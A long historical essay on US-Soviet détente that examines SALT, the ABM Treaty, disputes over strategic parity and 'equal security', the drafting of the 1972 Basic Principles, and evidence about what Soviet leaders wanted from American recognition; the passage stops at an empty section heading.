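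The trade was also temporary. Schlesinger thought the Soviets could have a large force of ICBMs with MIRVs by the early 1980s, and a missile that could lift four times the weight could eventually carry more warheads. The briefing notes listed an expected objection that the agreement "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority", since the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs but the Americans could not catch up in launchers. Senator Henry Jackson made much the same complaint, and the Senate then demanded equal numbers in any later treaty. Kissinger answered by comparing the agreement with what would have happened without one. The United States could add no new missiles before about 1978, while Soviet factories were in full production.

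At a 1973 meeting, everyone wanted equality, but Kissinger had to ask what they meant by it. Equality could mean an equal capacity to strike first, an equal capacity to strike back, equal numbers of launchers and warheads, or an equal ability to destroy the other society. Parity in the last sense already existed. Secretary of Defense Elliot Richardson called the existing arrangement, in which each side kept its own advantages, "asymmetrical parity", and he worried that it provided no way to reach a more equal outcome.

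Nixon cared at least as much about how the numbers looked. He told the meeting that the disparities were not critical to Soviet leaders, because they would see that any attack was too risky, but that America's friends would be frightened if the United States appeared to be "Number 2". Schlesinger thought the Soviets probably wanted to appear ahead for political and psychological reasons. If both men were right, launcher totals affected a country's perceived rank even where they made no difference to the outcome of a war, because foreign governments could compare launchers more easily than warheads or accuracy.

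### Equal security and the aircraft near Soviet borders

Soviet negotiators held that a fair balance had to count every threat a side faced, including the forces of the other side's allies, a principle they called equal security. They therefore proposed to treat as strategic any American or Soviet weapon that could reach the other country's territory. This definition would have included the American forward-based systems (nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe and Asia and on carriers) but excluded the Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, because they could not reach the United States.

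The same wording had unequal effects because of geography. The United States had allies close to the Soviet Union, while the Soviet Union's main allies were its own neighbours. Soviet planners had to reckon with bombers based in Europe as well as missiles in North Dakota, and could reasonably ask why only the missiles counted.

American negotiators replied that the talks should cover only intercontinental weapons. Their forward-based aircraft existed to counter the Soviet medium-range forces that threatened America's allies, and the Soviet definition would have limited the aircraft but not those forces. The United States would in effect have been bargaining over Western Europe's defence without the Europeans present. This was a good reason to refuse the Soviet proposal as it stood, but it did not answer the underlying complaint, since the American definition also left out weapons that could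 strike Soviet cities.

The disagreement helped stall the talks from the autumn of 1970 until the following spring. The Soviets then wanted to limit only missile defences and leave offensive weapons until later. The announcement of 20 May 1971 broke the deadlock by pairing a permanent treaty on defences with a partial, temporary freeze on offensive missiles. The narrower freeze made it possible to leave the aircraft out. The final text follows the American approach. An agreed statement defines an ICBM as a missile whose range exceeds the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union.

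Moscow still considered the matter open. On 22 April 1972, after a formal meeting during Kissinger's secret visit, Brezhnev took him aside to a window. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Brezhnev raised later steps in arms control and said that "your bases with your air force will have to come up". Kissinger replied, "This was always foreseen." He was agreeing only that the subject would arise, but Brezhnev could fairly conclude that Washington accepted it as a proper subject for negotiation. Soviet leaders thus signed the Interim Agreement as a first step, with part of their claim to equality still unmet.

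The Soviet delegation put a similar reservation about submarines on record. On 17 May its head, Vladimir Semenov, said that the United States and its NATO allies together could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. If the allies built more than they already had in service or under construction, the Soviet Union would have the right to add the same number. In his view the higher Soviet ceiling "only partially compensates" for the American advantage in overseas submarine bases, which later talks should eliminate. Gerard Smith, his American counterpart, rejected the reasoning a week later, and on 26 May both men repeated their positions.

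In the exchange, Semenov treated the ceiling of 62 as partial compensation for a disadvantage that the United States ought to acknowledge, while Kissinger treated it as a limit based on forecast Soviet shipbuilding. The negotiators got their signatures by leaving both interpretations in place, so an American could accept the number without accepting the Soviet reason for it.

Soviet negotiators returned to the subject as soon as the next round of talks began. Richardson's March 1973 summary of their demands said the United States should withdraw its forward-based aircraft and submarines, close their bases, and make the Interim Agreement permanent. That June, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the *Basic Principles of Negotiations on the Further Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1974), which recognized "each other's equal security interests". The document gave Moscow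 its phrase but did not mention aircraft or bases. At Vladivostok in November 1974 the Soviets dropped the demand to count forward-based systems, according to a State Department history held at the Reagan Library, and accepted equal overall totals. They may have decided that equal totals mattered more than continuing an argument they had failed to win for five years.

### What Washington was trying to do

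American leaders can hardly have meant SALT as a full acceptance of equality if they designed it to preserve a lead. The historian John Maurer has made the best-documented case that they did. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, which weakens the institutions that promote war; stability, which limits weapons that reward striking first; and advantage, which leaves a trusted country stronger than its rival. A government can pursue advantage through rules that look equal if they limit a technology that would help its rival more. Maurer thinks the ABM Treaty served all three aims. His later book, *Competitive Arms Control*, argues that Nixon, Kissinger and Melvin Laird, then Secretary of Defense, used the talks to steer nuclear competition towards areas where the United States was strong.

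Others see much less strategy in it. According to Senate testimony published by GovInfo, the United States treated SALT as a cooperative search for stability while Moscow competed for unilateral advantage. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the Pentagon's SALT negotiator Paul Nitze, presents Nixon and Kissinger as wanting a deal for the sake of détente and caring little about the details.

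The records support Maurer on offensive weapons. The briefing notes described the agreements as "tailored to our strategic position and our force structure", and Kissinger assured Haig that the agreements stopped nothing the United States had planned. Both documents were meant to answer critics, so they were likely to stress American gains. The minutes of March 1973 are harder to discount, because Nixon was speaking in secret to his own officials. He told Admiral Moorer that he wanted no "nonsense" about slowing necessary weapons tests to show good faith.

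The competitive reading fits missile defence less well. At the same meeting, Moorer said that the United States had begun SALT with two advantages, in missile defence and in MIRVs, and had already given up one of them. In 1969 Kissinger had liked the idea of an agreement that allowed hundreds of interceptors as well as MIRVs and many bombers. The eventual treaty allowed very few interceptors, mainly because Congress would not pay for more. Whether American leaders competed or cooperated on a programme seems to have depended on whether they had money for it.

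### Parity recorded and parity recognized

The Interim Agreement recorded Soviet strength more than it recognized Soviet rank. It froze both sides' launchers at the number already built or under construction. Kissinger later pointed out, in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, that the Pentagon had chosen the American totals long before. The agreement expired after five years, and under Article VII its terms were not to prejudice any later treaty. The Soviet lead in launchers did not signal higher standing either, since Washington had agreed to it on the understanding that American technology made up the difference.

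The ABM Treaty comes closer to recognition. It gave the Soviet Union the same rights as the United States, including one that it did not intend to use, and legally committed the United States to remaining vulnerable to Soviet retaliation. A government that still hoped to regain superiority would have had good reason to refuse. Congress had made the concession smaller, but the treaty also bound later presidents and Congresses that might have been willing to fund a defence.

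Washington recognized parity on its own definition, between the two countries' intercontinental forces. It did not accept the wider Soviet claim that equality had to take American allies and bases into account. It also attached a condition. On 9 May 1972 Smith told the Soviet delegation that the United States might have grounds to withdraw from the ABM Treaty if the two sides had not agreed on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years.

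## How the Basic Principles put equality into words

Soviet negotiators never got equal security into the missile agreements, but Brezhnev also tried to get it into a general declaration on relations between the two countries. When Kissinger came to Moscow in April 1972, Brezhnev had a draft ready, and Nixon signed a revised version just over five weeks later. The revisions determined how much equality the United States acknowledged and what it asked for at the same time.

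### Kissinger's assurance and Brezhnev's draft

Kissinger and Brezhnev first met on 21 April, at a government guest house, with the summit in some doubt. North Vietnam had begun a large offensive on 30 March, mostly with Soviet equipment. American bombers accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships in the air strikes that followed, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018). Kissinger wanted Soviet help in ending the offensive, and Brezhnev wanted the summit to go ahead.

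Kissinger talked about equality before he raised Vietnam. According to the Office of the Historian's record of the meeting, he gave some reasons why earlier summits had achieved so little. He said Americans may have felt in the past that they had to deal with Moscow "from a position of superior strength", but the Nixon administration was dealing with the Soviet Union from "an attitude of complete equal and no pretense of a position of strength". He added that the two countries were the strongest powers in the world and that no other country could take a global view of events. Brezhnev, who had already called negotiating from strength a complete waste of time, agreed.

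Kissinger gave up little by offering the assurance. He was about to ask a favour, and he had just promised Brezhnev that only the president would see the record of their talks. Because the remark would stay secret, no ally or senator could object to it, but Brezhnev could not show it to anyone either. A declaration signed by Nixon would be much more useful to him.

Brezhnev waited until the end of the meeting to hand over his draft declaration on the "Foundations of Mutual Relations" between the two countries. He called it a very important document and a considered proposal of the government and the party's Central Committee. He said he would welcome changes that made it "stronger, not weaker". He joked that if Kissinger weakened it, Moscow would announce that it had written a very fine draft and that Kissinger was to blame, and that if Kissinger strengthened it, Brezhnev would say Gromyko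 had misjudged how conciliatory the Americans were.

The Americans had already offered a draft communiqué for the end of the summit. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's adviser on Soviet affairs, told him in a memorandum of 30 March how to respond if Dobrynin brought "a communiqué text or comments on ours" (printed in *U.S.-Soviet Relations and the Spring Offensive in Vietnam*). But Moscow proposed the separate declaration of principles. Soviet diplomats seem to have liked the form, since Dobrynin had suggested the previous November that the summit also produce a set of principles on the Middle East.

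### The redrafting

Within three days Kissinger had a text to take home. He reported on the talks in telegrams, each published as *Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1972). On 23 April he told Haig that he had spent four hours with Gromyko on the Middle East and bilateral questions. The next day he wrote that he was bringing back a statement of principles for the two leaders to sign at the summit, and that no one knew about it. "It does not sound like much now," he admitted, but he predicted that people would hail it as a major event.

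Kissinger also told Haig on 23 April that the Soviets had so far made all the concessions and the Americans none. By then he had assured Brezhnev of complete equality and received the Soviet draft, and he evidently counted neither as a concession. He boasted to Nixon that they had "used the summit ruthlessly as a means of pressure" over Vietnam. A negotiator who thinks that wording concedes nothing will agree to it easily, and is less likely to ask what the other side believes it has gained.

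A third version of the principles survives from May 16, when Kissinger met Huang Hua, China's ambassador to the United Nations, in New York and read to him from a written summary of all twelve points. According to the Office of the Historian's record, Kissinger said that China was the only government he had informed and that he had told none of America's allies. He described the text as still under discussion. His summary already included most of the changes to the Soviet draft, thirteen days before the signing.

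### The draft and the signed text compared

The Soviet draft and the final text both have twelve points. Eleven of the draft's points survive in recognizable form, including those on trade, science, culture, arms limitation and regular exchanges of views. The negotiators dropped the draft's last point, on working conditions for embassies, and added a third point on the two countries' special responsibility for peace. Brezhnev supplied an unofficial English translation with his draft, so small differences, such as "unswervingly" becoming "faithfully", may come from translation.

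The table gives the passages on equality and restraint. The signed wording comes from the copy that Malik and Bush sent to the Security Council.

| Subject | Soviet draft, 21 April | Signed text, 29 May | Is the signed version in Kissinger's summary of 16 May? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful coexistence | "the sole acceptable and essential basis" of relations | "no alternative" to it "in the nuclear age" | Yes |
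| War | Act so "as not to allow a military collision" | "do their utmost to avoid military confrontations" and prevent nuclear war | No |
| Restraint | A "will to negotiate", but no promise of restraint | "always exercise restraint", and negotiate in a spirit of reciprocity | Yes |
| Unilateral advantage | Nothing | Efforts to obtain it at the other's expense are "inconsistent with these objectives" | No |
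| Security | "the principle of the equal security of the Parties" | "the security interests of the parties based on the principle of equality" | Yes |
| Force | Both renounce its use or threat | Both renounce its use or threat | Yes |
| Special responsibility | Nothing | Both have one, like the other permanent members of the Security Council | In part |
| Special rights | Neither claims them or accepts anyone else's claim | The same, plus "the sovereign equality of all states" | Yes |

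The Soviet draft would have had the United States recognize peaceful coexistence, a principle of Soviet doctrine, as the only acceptable basis for relations. The signed version justifies peaceful coexistence by the existence of nuclear weapons, a reason an American could accept without accepting anything Marxist. That looks like an American change, since it weakens the Soviet formula. But the term stayed, and from then on Soviet officials could point out that an American president had signed a document containing it.

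**Equal security.** The draft made "recognition and implementation" of equal security a prerequisite for peaceful relations. If Nixon had signed this, Soviet negotiators could have quoted it whenever they asked the United States to withdraw its forward-based systems. The signed version drops "implementation", and in it each government recognizes that the other has security interests and that neither side's interests count for more. The record does not show who made this change, but it was almost certainly an American, since Moscow went on demanding equal security for years.

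The Soviet phrase reappeared in the joint communiqué issued the same day, in which both governments promised to continue the arms talks with "observance of the principle of equal security". The arms talks were where the phrase could most harm the American position. Kissinger and Gromyko edited the communiqué in the last days of the summit. According to the Office of the Historian's account of that session, they went through the paragraphs on SALT and argued over single adjectives, but neither man mentioned equal security. Kissinger may have thought the phrase harmless in a communiqué, or he may have conceded it in exchange for something else.

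The renunciation of force added little, because both countries had already accepted the same obligation in the United Nations Charter. Moscow had wanted a more specific pledge. Kissinger told Huang that the Soviets had separately proposed that the two countries renounce using nuclear weapons against each other. Washington had answered that it could not consider an agreement implying a right to use them against anyone else. Such a pact would have set the two superpowers apart from all other states more sharply than anything in the Basic Principles did, at the expense of China and the European allies.

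Kissinger claimed more credit than he deserved for the eleventh principle, which denies special rights. He told Huang that Washington had inserted this principle because the United States did not recognize the Brezhnev Doctrine, the Soviet claim to a right to intervene in other socialist countries, as Moscow had in Czechoslovakia in 1968. But the Soviet draft already denied special rights, so the Americans can have added only the sentence about the sovereign equality of all states. Kissinger had a motive to exaggerate because he wanted to convince Beijing that Washington was not dividing up the world with Moscow. He also said that he was insisting on the twelfth principle, which protects earlier obligations to other countries, but that too was in the Soviet draft.

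Soviet drafters are very unlikely to have meant their sentence on special rights to repeal the Brezhnev Doctrine. They probably had American claims in mind. Each government could therefore accept the sentence while assuming that it applied mainly to the other.

The promises of restraint and reciprocity probably came from the American side. Kissinger used both words with Brezhnev on 21 April, before he saw the Soviet draft. He said the two countries could "cooperate to exercise restraint" where they differed, and that Washington was dealing with Moscow "on the basis of complete reciprocity". Neither word appears in the Soviet draft, but both were in the text by 16 May.

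The origin of the clause on unilateral advantage, over which the two governments later quarrelled, is hard to establish. The April draft has nothing like it. The paper from which Kissinger read to Huang summarizes the rest of the second principle (restraint, reciprocity, equality and the renunciation of force) but omits it. One side may have added the clause in the last two weeks, or Kissinger may have skipped it. None of the three versions names an author, and the content does not show who wrote it, because the clause was useful to both governments. Americans could invoke it against Soviet arms deliveries in the Third World, and Soviet commentators against the American pursuit of military superiority.

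### Did Washington accept the Soviet draft?

Some histories hold that the United States accepted the Soviet text without significant changes. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* criticizes the declaration for substituting appearance for substance and says it "was bound to bring disappointment".

The claim about the draft is right for most of the document. The Americans worked from a Soviet draft, kept almost all of its points in almost the same order, and left its most characteristic term, "peaceful coexistence," in the first sentence of the first principle. They changed little of importance in the points on trade, science and culture.

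It is wrong for the second principle, which deals with security and conduct. In their draft, the Soviets asked for equal security and said they were willing to negotiate. The signed text contains a vaguer form of equality and adds promises of restraint, reciprocity and no unilateral advantage. Brezhnev had asked for changes that would strengthen the document. He got them on restraint, at least on paper, but lost the phrase about security that his negotiators valued. The disputes of the following years were largely about sentences that were not in his draft.

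The new third principle is harder to judge as a status concession. A "special responsibility" for preventing conflict sounds like an acknowledgement of superpower rank, but the text assigns the same responsibility to every permanent member of the Security Council, including Britain, France and China. The Soviet Union had been a permanent member since 1945 and did not need Nixon to confirm that status.

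### What the declaration did

Nixon and Brezhnev took on almost no legal obligations by signing the Basic Principles. Unlike the ABM Treaty, which needed the Senate's consent, the document has no ratification procedure. It sets no term, provides no way to decide whether a government has broken it, and sets no penalty for doing so. It also leaves "restraint" and "unilateral advantage" undefined, so almost anything a rival does could count as seeking an advantage, including selling arms to an ally, courting a neutral government, or the American opening to China. The twelfth principle left earlier obligations to other countries untouched, so neither side had to loosen an alliance, and Moscow could argue that its duties to its Warsaw Pact allies came first.

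An unenforceable promise can still matter politically, because if a government breaks it, its opponent can quote it. Kissinger was well aware of this when negotiating other texts. While they were editing the communiqué, Gromyko asked for a statement that European borders were inviolable, noting that earlier presidents had said so. Kissinger answered that no earlier administration had agreed to say so jointly with Moscow, and that a joint document differed from private statements. The published communiqué nevertheless lists the "inviolability of frontiers" among its principles for Europe. By Kissinger's own standard, the signed declaration committed Washington to far more than his private assurance of 21 April had.

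None of the twelve principles calls the Soviet Union a superpower or the equal of the United States in power. The first lists equality beside sovereignty and non-interference. The eleventh extends sovereign equality to all states, so it gives the Soviet Union no status that smaller countries lack. Only the second principle connects equality with the security of the two countries themselves.

Most of the recognition therefore came from the circumstances of the signing, from which foreign governments could draw a conclusion about Soviet rank without studying the second principle. An American president had travelled to Moscow and signed, with the Soviet leader alone, a general statement of how their countries would behave, and its wording was largely Soviet. Brezhnev signed as General Secretary of the Communist Party, although Podgorny was the formal head of state, so Nixon was also accepting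 a party leader as his counterpart.

One sentence of the Basic Principles rules out efforts to gain at the other side's expense, and the next makes recognition of each side's security interests, on the basis of equality, a condition of peaceful relations. The declaration does not make equal treatment depend on restraint. An American could still read the two sentences as a bargain that exchanged one for the other, while a Soviet reader could take equality as a fact that the Americans had at last admitted.

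The two promises also differed in timing. The United States delivered most of the recognition on the day of the signing and could not easily take it back. The Soviet Union would have to show restraint in every new crisis, under conditions that nobody could foresee in May 1972. The United States would have to do the same, but it had not been the one asking for recognition.

### The principles agreed with China

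In the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, three months before the Basic Principles, the United States and China endorsed a list of principles that included non-interference, equality and peaceful coexistence. Kissinger told Huang that the Soviet proposal was "somewhat similar". Nixon had therefore already accepted the phrase "peaceful coexistence" with Beijing, which made accepting it with Moscow a smaller concession to Brezhnev.

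The Basic Principles differ from the Shanghai Communiqué in form and in their treatment of third countries. The shared principles in Shanghai were one part of a longer communiqué, in which the two governments also set out their disagreements separately and at length, while Brezhnev got a separate document for the US-Soviet principles. The Shanghai text also opposed any country's attempt to establish hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region, a clause the Chinese aimed chiefly at the Soviet Union. The Basic Principles contain no such clause and state that the development of US-Soviet relations is not directed against third countries.

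Kissinger thought the Chinese had needed principles to justify the visit at home. In a talk a week after he returned from China, transcribed in the Nixon Foundation's *HAK Briefing For White House Staff 3 7 72* (2019), he said that Americans could justify the visit on practical grounds. Chinese leaders, he said, had to reorient a whole pattern of thinking in a society that prided itself on its principles, and so "some basic principles had to be found to explain why this was done". If he saw the Soviet draft the same way, as something a communist government needed in order to justify itself at home, that would help explain why he did not regard agreeing to it as a concession.

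Kissinger still preferred the Soviet documents. On 24 April he told Nixon that the final communiqué for Moscow was "far stronger and more substantive" than the Beijing one, and that the Moscow talks had avoided the "nightmarish confrontations" of the Chinese negotiations. Three weeks later he offered Huang any agreement that Washington had signed or would sign with Moscow, adapted to Chinese conditions. That offer covered the declaration, and Brezhnev, who had complained on 21 April about Nixon's toast in Shanghai, would probably have disliked it.

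### How the two sides presented it

At first, the two governments publicly described the Basic Principles in much the same way. In their joint communiqué, they declared a "firm intention" to act on them, and leaders in both countries called the declaration a kind of charter for détente. Both leaders had some need for a charter, since Nixon had to keep domestic support for dealing with a rival that Americans had opposed for 25 years, and Brezhnev had to reconcile détente with Soviet ideology.

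The two sides differed in emphasis when they explained what the other had accepted. Writing in February 1973, Arbatov presented the declaration as the "contractual formulation" of a change from Cold War dogmas to peaceful coexistence. The text had no means of enforcement, so the word "contractual" suggests that he wanted Soviet readers to regard the American commitment as binding. He praised the clause on unilateral advantage as a welcome contrast to the American belief in "military superiority" and "positions of strength". Kissinger had privately disowned "positions of strength" on 21 April. Arbatov could now tell the Soviet public that the United States had disowned both ideas in writing, although the clause did not go that far.

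Kissinger, by contrast, had told the Chinese that the declaration restrained Moscow by ending the Brezhnev Doctrine. Both men relied on sentences that were in the text, but each described a general rule that applied to both countries as a limit on the other country.

The political scientist Alexander George (1983) devoted a chapter of *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry* to the origins of the agreement and what the two sides expected from it. The book studied how the superpowers tried to cooperate to prevent crises. Preventing a crisis is harder for rivals than managing one, because they must agree beforehand on what each may do in other countries, while the danger is still remote and the advantage is within reach. Once a confrontation has begun, both leaders can see the danger and have an urgent reason to talk.

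The declaration was a weak tool for that purpose. The second principle commits both governments to preventing dangerous situations, and the fifth provides for exchanges of views at the highest level "when necessary". But neither principle requires a government to warn the other of a coming war or to consult it before arming a client, and the declaration names no region of the world. The agreement on incidents at sea, signed four days earlier, was much narrower, but it gave ship captains procedures to follow.

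Kissinger's estimate of the Basic Principles seems to have fallen over time. In April 1972 he expected the declaration to be a major event. In his much later *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, he called the treaty on missile defence and the five-year freeze the most important agreements of the summit, and mentioned the Basic Principles in only one sentence, as a statement the two sides "also published".

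## What Soviet leaders said they wanted

The Basic Principles show what wording Brezhnev could get from Nixon, but not how much Brezhnev cared about it. Evidence of that comes from Soviet speeches, private talks with Americans, internal Soviet documents, memoirs and American intelligence. All the speakers and writers had an audience in mind, and most had some reason to exaggerate or hide the Soviet wish for recognition.

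### Speeches at home

At the Communist Party congress of 1971, Gromyko told delegates that no significant international question could now be settled without the Soviet Union or against its wishes. He presented this as a fact about Soviet power and did not ask Washington for anything. A government that says it needs a rival to confirm its standing admits that its standing is lower, so public speeches may understate how much Soviet leaders wanted American recognition. They may also overstate Soviet confidence. Gromyko, for example, was telling the party how well its foreign policy had worked.

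Brezhnev told the Soviet trade unions on 20 March 1972, two months before the summit, that the arms talks would succeed only if both sides accepted equal security and observed it in practice. He called his approach to Nixon's visit "businesslike and realistic". He also condemned the "gangster-like bombing" of North Vietnam, promised to keep helping the Vietnamese, and hailed strikers in Britain and Italy. The speech is reprinted in *Following Lenin's Course* (Brezhnev, 1975).

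Brezhnev was about to receive an American president in the middle of the Vietnam War and had to show that he was still a revolutionary. The speech is therefore good evidence of what he thought he could safely say at home about Washington. It is weaker evidence that he valued rank for its own sake, because equal security also had a practical meaning for Soviet negotiators, who wanted the American aircraft near their borders to count toward arms limits.

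### Nixon's toast in Shanghai

On 27 February 1972, at the last banquet of his visit to China, Nixon said in a toast that the American and Chinese peoples held the future of the world in their hands. Three weeks later, Brezhnev quoted the toast when he addressed the trade unions. He said that normal relations between Washington and Beijing were natural and that he would judge them by what the two governments did. But he took the toast as a sign that the talks had covered more than relations between the two countries.

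Brezhnev brought up Nixon's remark again at his first meeting with Kissinger, on 21 April. According to the Office of the Historian's record, Kissinger had just called the United States and the Soviet Union the two strongest powers in the world, and Brezhnev said this reminded him of the remark, which he had not intended to mention so early. Kissinger confirmed the quotation but said Nixon made it at the end of a very long banquet with a great deal of mao tai, a strong Chinese spirit, and that it was not a worked-out policy statement. Brezhnev asked whether Nixon now felt "a bit bad about it". Soon afterwards Kissinger assured him that peace and progress depended on their two countries, and Brezhnev agreed that together they could play "a decisive role in the world" if they pursued peace.

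The next day, during their private talk, Kissinger complained that Soviet personnel were spreading rumours of military discussions between Americans and Chinese. In the Office of the Historian's account, Brezhnev connected this with the toast, saying the remark had "circled the world" and "gave us concern". Kissinger replied that China was very important in Asia and might have a role elsewhere in 10 or 15 years, but that peace now depended on Washington and Moscow, which could settle matters concretely.

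Nixon's toast to China did not change Soviet missiles or territory, and it would have taken nothing from Brezhnev if he had wanted only an acknowledgement of Soviet power. But being Washington's only recognized equal also set the Soviet Union above China, its rival for the leadership of world communism, and Moscow would lose that advantage if Washington recognized China as an equal too. Nixon had also spoken of two peoples, the Americans and the Chinese, which left out the Soviets.

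Brezhnev could also have worried that an American president who spoke of running the world with China was hinting at an alliance. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969. The second conversation supports this reading of the toast, since it began with rumours of military talks. But in the first, Brezhnev thought of the toast when Kissinger named the world's strongest powers, before anyone had mentioned troops, which supports the reading about rank. He may not have separated the two worries.

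### Flattery and bargaining

Soviet leaders could speak more freely to Kissinger in private than to a congress, but they still wanted something from him. Brezhnev told him that the Soviet people still had very good feelings for Franklin Roosevelt, and that he had found an old photograph of himself with Nixon. At the end of the talk in which he complained about the toast, Brezhnev said it would be to America's advantage to extend credits to the Soviet Union, predicted an American energy shortage within a few years, and offered gas through a pipeline. He called this "the purport of our policy."

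Governments may lend more readily to a country they treat as an equal. If so, a leader who cared only about credits would have good reason to ask for respect, and would do so in much the same words as a leader who wanted respect for its own sake.

Dobrynin used moral language to support a material demand when he met Kissinger in early 1972. According to Kissinger's account, published by the Office of the Historian, Kissinger objected that the latest Soviet proposal on missile defences would in practice give Moscow a three-to-one advantage, and Dobrynin replied that it was a question of justice.

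At the same meeting Dobrynin said that people in Moscow were "extremely emotional" about China, and that whenever Washington made a move that looked pro-Chinese, the anti-American members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, got the upper hand. This may well have been true, but it was also useful for an ambassador to say, since it gave Nixon a reason to keep his distance from Beijing. Dobrynin added that Soviet studies had found the Americans could do little of substance with the Chinese. If the leaders believed those studies and were still upset, a slight to their status explains their reaction better than fear does. But Dobrynin may have mentioned the studies only to make the Chinese connection seem less valuable to Kissinger.

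Soviet complaints are harder to dismiss as flattery. After détente had failed, Time's *Moscow's Hard Line* described Gromyko as feeling betrayed by what Moscow saw as an American repudiation of superpower equality. He had sarcastically asked Americans whether they were going to allow the Soviet Union "to have any foreign policy at all". But he had a motive to blame Washington for détente's collapse, and the feeling of betrayal is the magazine's interpretation.

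The records of private talks also need care. Burr (2007), in *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador*, compared Kissinger's and Dobrynin's notes of the same meetings. Dobrynin's are usually fuller, because the Politburo wanted complete reports, while Kissinger could brief Nixon in person. In September 1970 they argued about a Soviet submarine base in Cuba. In Kissinger's version, he told Dobrynin that Moscow had to choose between conciliation and confrontation, but Dobrynin's version has none of this language. Burr suspects that Kissinger may have added it to satisfy Nixon. The account of Brezhnev's complaints about the toast also comes from the American side, but it is probably reliable, since Brezhnev had already made the same complaint in public.

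### What they wrote for each other

Papers written for the Politburo come closest to showing what the leadership discussed. The officials who wrote them had no need to please Americans, though they did have to please their superiors. Gromyko sent Dobrynin's July 1969 report on a talk with Kissinger to every full and candidate member of the Politburo, so the whole leadership could follow what Washington was telling the Soviet ambassador.

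The cables that Burr describes are mostly about leverage. In December 1970 Kissinger hinted that Moscow should not give high-level meetings to Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator who hoped to run against Nixon. Dobrynin advised his government to receive Muskie, because such visits could put pressure on the president. When Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing became public in July 1971, Dobrynin's first reaction was that the Americans and Chinese would use their new relations "to exert pressure on us". He was worried about Soviet bargaining power, although the same news could also have hurt Soviet pride.

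Some later Soviet papers are full of Marxist language. Pomar, Stoner and colleagues discuss several in *Book Review Roundtable*, a debate about Sergey Radchenko's history of Soviet foreign policy, *To Run the World*. In December 1979 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, warned Brezhnev that the gains of the 1978 Afghan revolution could be lost. In September 1980 Brezhnev called the unrest in Poland a new type of offensive by "the class enemy". Gorbachev, by contrast, was pleased to tell his Politburo that world public opinion had begun to see the Soviet Union differently. The papers show both a sense of revolutionary duty and a concern for standing, but these three date from well after the 1972 summit and are weak evidence of what Brezhnev wanted from Nixon.

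Soviet officials' recollections also conflict on how much ideology mattered. At a conference in 1994, Dobrynin called ideology the "driving factor" in the invasion of Afghanistan. Radchenko quotes Anatoly Chernyaev, later Gorbachev's foreign-policy aide, as saying that Soviet officials were not foolish enough to indulge in ideology when dealing with states that could easily tell them to get lost. Both men could be right, since Dobrynin was talking about a communist client and Chernyaev about stronger capitalist countries. But Dobrynin had spent much of his career on détente and knew by 1994 how the invasion had damaged it, so he had reason to blame the ideologues.

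### The CIA's guess in 1974

On 25 April 1974 American intelligence analysts set out how détente might look to Soviet leaders. The CIA's *Detente* (1974) described three broad positions.

| Position | What détente offered | What Moscow would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Détente as a breathing spell | Time to build up the economy and the armed forces; gains so far included American acknowledgement of Soviet strategic equality | Change little in its aims abroad or its policies at home |
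| Détente as a means to modernize | Western technology and capital, and money freed from defence | Negotiate earnestly and stop insisting on marginal advantages |
| Opposition to détente | Nothing but encouragement for the West to attack communism | Stay armed and vigilant, and support revolutionaries everywhere |

The supporters of a breathing spell also counted among Soviet gains a role in settling almost every international problem, Western acceptance of Soviet claims in Europe, and the isolation of China. They expected the Soviet Union eventually to become the world's leading power. In this account, the leaders most satisfied by American recognition saw the least need to change Soviet policy in return, while those prepared to make real concessions wanted technology and capital.

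The analysts imagined supporters and opponents of détente in Moscow arguing about the Middle East, where Washington had publicly acknowledged that the Soviet Union had a legitimate role. Supporters would say that the acknowledgement was symbolically important because it showed countries in the region that they still had to take Moscow into account. Opponents would reply that Washington had merely recognized a reality that the Soviet Union had created with years of effort, billions of roubles and a navy in the Mediterranean. Someone who thinks the Soviet Union had already earned recognition in this way will feel no obligation to give the Americans anything in return.

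The analysts had no transcript of such an argument. They called their evidence circumstantial and their summary "overly rationalized", and they doubted that the Politburo was conducting a comprehensive review of détente. The memorandum is therefore better evidence of what informed Americans found plausible in 1974 than of what any Soviet leader thought.

### Radchenko's argument

Radchenko draws on far more Soviet material than the CIA had, including Brezhnev's personal files. He argues that Soviet leaders from Stalin onwards sought legitimacy, by which he mainly means their country's rightful place, and their own, in the world's hierarchy. He compares them to an author who praises his own book everywhere but still needs readers to buy it or a jury to give it a prize. They most wanted recognition from the United States, the only other superpower.

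According to Radchenko, Soviet leaders needed recognition from abroad more in the Brezhnev years because official ideology was persuading fewer people and the economy was disappointing. Recognition helped make up for both. In the chapter *Detente*, Radchenko (2024) argues that Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 made Brezhnev see the need to engage with the United States. Brezhnev then took a political risk by receiving Nixon during the Vietnam War, found that they had much in common, and tried to end the Cold War through something close to joint Soviet-American rule.

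The dates only partly support this. Brezhnev invited Nixon to Moscow six months before Nixon went to Beijing, so the Beijing visit cannot explain the invitation. But it may help explain why Brezhnev kept the invitation open after the United States mined Haiphong harbor.

Brezhnev also wanted legitimacy as the leader of world revolution, and Radchenko thinks the conflict between the two aims weakened détente. When Brezhnev posed with Nixon in the United States in 1973, some in the Eastern bloc thought he looked as if he had joined the American imperialists in running the world. The CIA's analysts had expected Soviet critics to make a similar argument about the Third World, that if Moscow claimed a special responsibility alongside Washington, it would lose its claim to lead revolutionary movements and China would take its place.

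American recognition therefore hurt Moscow's revolutionary reputation, but the United States did not benefit from that harm. To repair his reputation, a Soviet leader might well have supported revolutionaries more visibly, which is the opposite of the restraint Washington hoped for.

Radchenko also holds that Soviet leaders could gain recognition as America's chief adversary as well as its chief partner. If so, they did not need American goodwill to get it, because they could also get it through a confrontation that forced Washington to take them seriously. Recognition as a partner could persuade them to show restraint only if they valued it more than the standing they could gain by being feared.

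### The objections, and Radchenko's reply

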